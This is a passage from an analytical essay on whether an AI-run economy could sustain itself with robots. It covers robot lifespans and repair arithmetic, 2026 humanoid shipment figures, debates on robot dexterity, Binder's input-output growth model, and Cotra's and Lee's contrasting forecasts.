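0.5/2 + 0.5/5 + 3/20 + 0.2 = 70%

The remaining 30% can build new robots, chips and infrastructure. This takes 4 years of labour per new robot, so the robot population grows by 7.5% a year. These inputs are illustrative guesses, but they show how much growth depends on the robots' service life.

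| Robot's service life | Labour needed to stand still | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 145% | The population shrinks |
| 1 year | 95% | It doubles in about 55 years |
| 2 years | 70% | It doubles in about 9 years |
| 5 years | 55% | It doubles in about 6 years |

With these inputs, robots must last at least 11 months for the population to sustain itself. Chip lifespan matters less, since doubling it from five years to ten would reduce the share of labour needed to maintain the population by only 5 percentage points.

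The amount of work each robot does matters even more. If the two-year robots worked four times as fast, keeping their population constant would take only 17.5% of their labour, and the population could double in about ten months. A person who expects robots to match people and one who expects slow, clumsy robots can therefore get very different forecasts from the same model.

Robots that break down often could still maintain themselves if repairs were quick. Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. If another robot could fix it in four hours, the two would lose eight hours of work between them, about 5% of a 168-hour week. If the repair took four days, they would lose 192 hours, more than the broken robot could work in a week. A useful measure of reliability would include both the time between failures and the labour needed to fix them.

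### The robots of 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research. It also cites a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from China alone. The head of another industry body put China's total above 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

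The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a humanoid. Agibot, the largest maker, sells some models on wheels, and its rival Unitree argues that these shouldn't count, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

All the counts point to rapid growth. Counterpoint's count is nearly 300% higher than a year earlier, and the firm expects more than 50,000 shipments for the whole year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. Morgan Stanley also raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, as Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*.

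Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI population would need. In Counterpoint's figures, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and producing training data, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received fewer than 4,000 robots. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* reports that Smart Analytics puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. The two sources may not conflict, since Counterpoint's figures also give about 70% if performers and guides count as commercial. The article also reports that relatively few robots yet do economically useful work.

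In a trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. The trial lasted 11 months, so the robots worked fewer hours than one full-time worker would have in that time. The trial shows that robots can do a repetitive job in a real factory, but not that they can do the varied repairs that keep a factory running.

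Some of the newest humanoid robots run for about four hours on a charge. No manufacturer seems to have published how long its humanoids work between repairs, so we don't have a value for the most important term in the survival condition.

Smart Analytics forecasts 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, or growth of about 70% a year. At that rate, manufacturers would have made about 29 million by the end of 2036, or about 123 million if output doubled every year instead. Lee thinks replacing people would take 100 million to a billion robots. Only doubling would reach that range within ten years, and many of the early robots would have worn out by then.

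### Whether robots need better hands

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, doubts that today's humanoids will ever have the necessary skill. According to Fortune (2026), he calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. Developers had huge collections of speech and images to train AI on, but have nothing comparable for touch. Some companies train humanoids on videos of people at work, but the videos don't show how hard a hand presses.

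In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks expects there to be plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoid robots. He also doubts that robots will get cheaper the way chips did, because a machine that lifts real objects can't keep shrinking. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that prices might eventually fall by a factor of four.

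Even a fourfold fall in price might be enough to make humanoid robots worth buying. Binder says they currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a $200,000 robot fell to $50,000 and could replace a person around the clock at $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in about ten weeks. The objection about touch is more serious because it concerns whether the robot could do the work at all.

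One reply is that robots don't need to copy the human hand. Collier, the interviewer in *Asterisk*, mentions the argument that they could combine pressure sensors with infrared and other sensors, much as self-driving cars add radar to cameras. IBTimes Australia reports that the fingertip sensors on Figure's latest robot detect a force of 3 grams.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that people have long done skilled work with crude mechanical hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robot arms. He concludes that control has been the problem and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would solve it. He defines AGI as AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Engineers could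 also redesign the work, for example by mounting a tool on a robot arm so that the arm doesn't have to grip a handle.

These examples show that many jobs don't require a human hand, but not how fast a robot would do them. An AI population whose robots could do every job but took ten times as long as people would probably shrink, because it couldn't replace its machines in time.

Cotra also thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. She expects automation of physical work to progress as it did in software, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time before broadly trained models learned many skills together. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

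### Specialised machines and microscopic ones

Lee thinks most automation will use robots simpler than humanoids, because for most tasks they can do 90% of the work more cheaply and reliably, as long as a person brings them the parts. He expects self-driving trucks and robots bolted to factory floors to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest.

This route could make industry far more productive without making AI self-sufficient. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. But the factories would still stop if those people disappeared. Binder thinks engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by the time labour ran short, but those tasks, like the vitamin parts in a closure analysis, are left until last because they are hard.

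A third route would replace much of today's industry with technology closer to biology. Cotra suggests that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Very capable AI could direct people and robots in a laboratory to invent these machines.

Each bacterium makes its own parts from simple chemicals, so even a microscopic system can reproduce itself. But nobody has built a microscopic machine that reproduces and can run a large AI model. Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers still can't build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He doesn't rule out biological machines, but thinks they might need technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra thinks AI far more intelligent than people might invent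 such machines much sooner, which explains some of the difference between their forecasts.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

Suppose machines could do all the work. How fast could they multiply? Binder answers this with US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. For example, making cars takes steel, and making steel takes iron ore and electricity. He writes the balance as, in effect,

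x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is the output of each industry, A the materials it uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment and K the equipment it needs. The growth rate g is the fastest at which all the industries can expand together if nobody consumes anything. The survival condition above is a much simpler version of the same idea.

Binder then adds the costs and delays one at a time. The table shows his results for factories that run day and night, with breaks for maintenance.

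| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Adding the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Adding harder mining and replacing fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Adding construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Adding consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The price of robots does not affect the result much, because most of the investment goes into machinery, buildings and metals. In the third part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows production methods to change and gets doubling times of four to eight months.

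These limits apply to an economy already arranged for growth, where machinery makes up about 17% of output instead of 1%. Today's economy would first have to build that machinery. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Forethought, a research group, has studied a similar "industrial explosion". *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, describes three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. Forethought's post *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

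Commenters on that post disagree about how fast robots could multiply. One argues that the post underestimates the shortest possible doubling time for a factory powered by solar panels. To double, the factory's panels have to supply the energy to make a second factory, including its panels. As an illustration, if that took 2,000 kWh for each kilowatt of panels, and each kilowatt averaged 200 W over day and night, doubling would take more than a year, however capable the robots were.

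The strongest criticism of Binder's model comes from a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, who thinks advanced chip production could hold everything else back because it is complex and takes a long time to expand. Binder replies that chips make up a small part of the equipment the economy needs, but admits that he hasn't investigated this in detail and that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chips into a larger sector.

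That seems a real weakness, because the tables measure industries in dollars. A rare machine that costs little compared with the whole economy barely affects the modeled growth rate, even if nothing could run without it. The model also assumes full automation, and therefore closure, so we can use it to estimate how fast a self-sufficient economy might grow, but not whether anyone could build one. A reader who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), makes much the same point, that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

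Other commenters ask who would buy all the output, since people don't want a new car every other day. One answer is that governments could use it in an arms race, which has no natural limit. Another commenter points out that the four hours of battery storage Binder assumed for solar power isn't enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agrees.

### What owners would choose to build

People own the factories, so AI might never run them without human help, even if it could. But Cotra doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry likes new technology and already automates its own research.

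Lee's account of specialised machines suggests that cost could delay self-sufficiency for longer. An owner who can hire someone for $60,000 a year has no reason to spend $500,000 a year on a machine for the same job. As long as people are available, owners may never pay to automate the last 1% of the work, even if the technology exists. Self-sufficiency has value only if people are gone or refuse to work, and few businesses plan for that.

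Governments may also limit the supply of robots. An ninh Thủ đô reports that in July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots on national security grounds. Yamakawa suggests that people might deliberately keep AI dependent on them to give themselves bargaining power.

Binder thinks competition would make restraint hard to sustain, because a country that built automated factories would soon have much more industry and more weapons than one that refused. He calculates that if two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in such a race. But countries would be competing on output, which they could increase enormously while keeping a few people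 at every mine.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* measures how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital and how much to workers, across the whole supply chain. Suppose a $100 device contains $70 of parts, and its assembler pays $10 in wages and keeps $20. If the parts maker pays $40 in wages and keeps $30, capital's share is $50, or 50%. At 100%, nobody at any stage would be paid for working, and the loop of machines producing machines would be complete.

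In July 2026, capital's share of income was flat or slightly falling in electronics but rising across the whole economy. The lab found no decisive evidence at that time that AI was transforming the economy. The measure is imperfect because high profits make a company look more automated than it is.

### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Possible | Less than 10% |
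| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Less than 10% |
| Within 20 years | More likely than not | Less than 10% |
| Median | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure given | 10% to 20% |

Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate software and physical work at the same time, and that AI will become intelligent enough to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. She thinks forecasters could then reasonably extrapolate from the growth in robot production, as they do with solar panels and batteries.

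Lee draws on his reporting about machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years ago he saw Starship's small delivery robots on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving taxis also work, but the company needs years to build more cars and get approval to run them. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots, and he doesn't think that prototype is close.

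Lee's examples are good evidence that a working prototype doesn't guarantee fast growth. They are less convincing if AI can soon do much of the engineering, since neither Starship nor Waymo had that help. But Cotra's argument depends on progress in many places at once, and a single missing part could delay the whole population. Her ten-year forecast therefore looks hard to meet with robots alone, though rapid growth in output makes it harder to dismiss than it would have been a year ago.

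They largely agree on what to watch. Cotra would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots manufacturers make. She also wants to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand today. If it could, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall with production, but if nobody knows how to build one, the delay could be much longer. She would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, or if machines weren't taking over more of the work of making chips and power.

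Lee would watch the cost of humanoid robots and how easy they are to repair, as well as their numbers and abilities. He and Cotra disagree about specialised robots. If specialised robots spread quickly while manufacturers made few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role, while Cotra would count it as progress if it reduced the number of people the AI population needs.

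Lee would think self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if the robots were mediocre, because people could redesign machines to suit clumsy hands, for example with bigger knobs. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were more than three times those of a year earlier, so this condition may already be partly met. But most of the robots went to shows, laboratories and reception areas, and there are still no public figures on how often they break.
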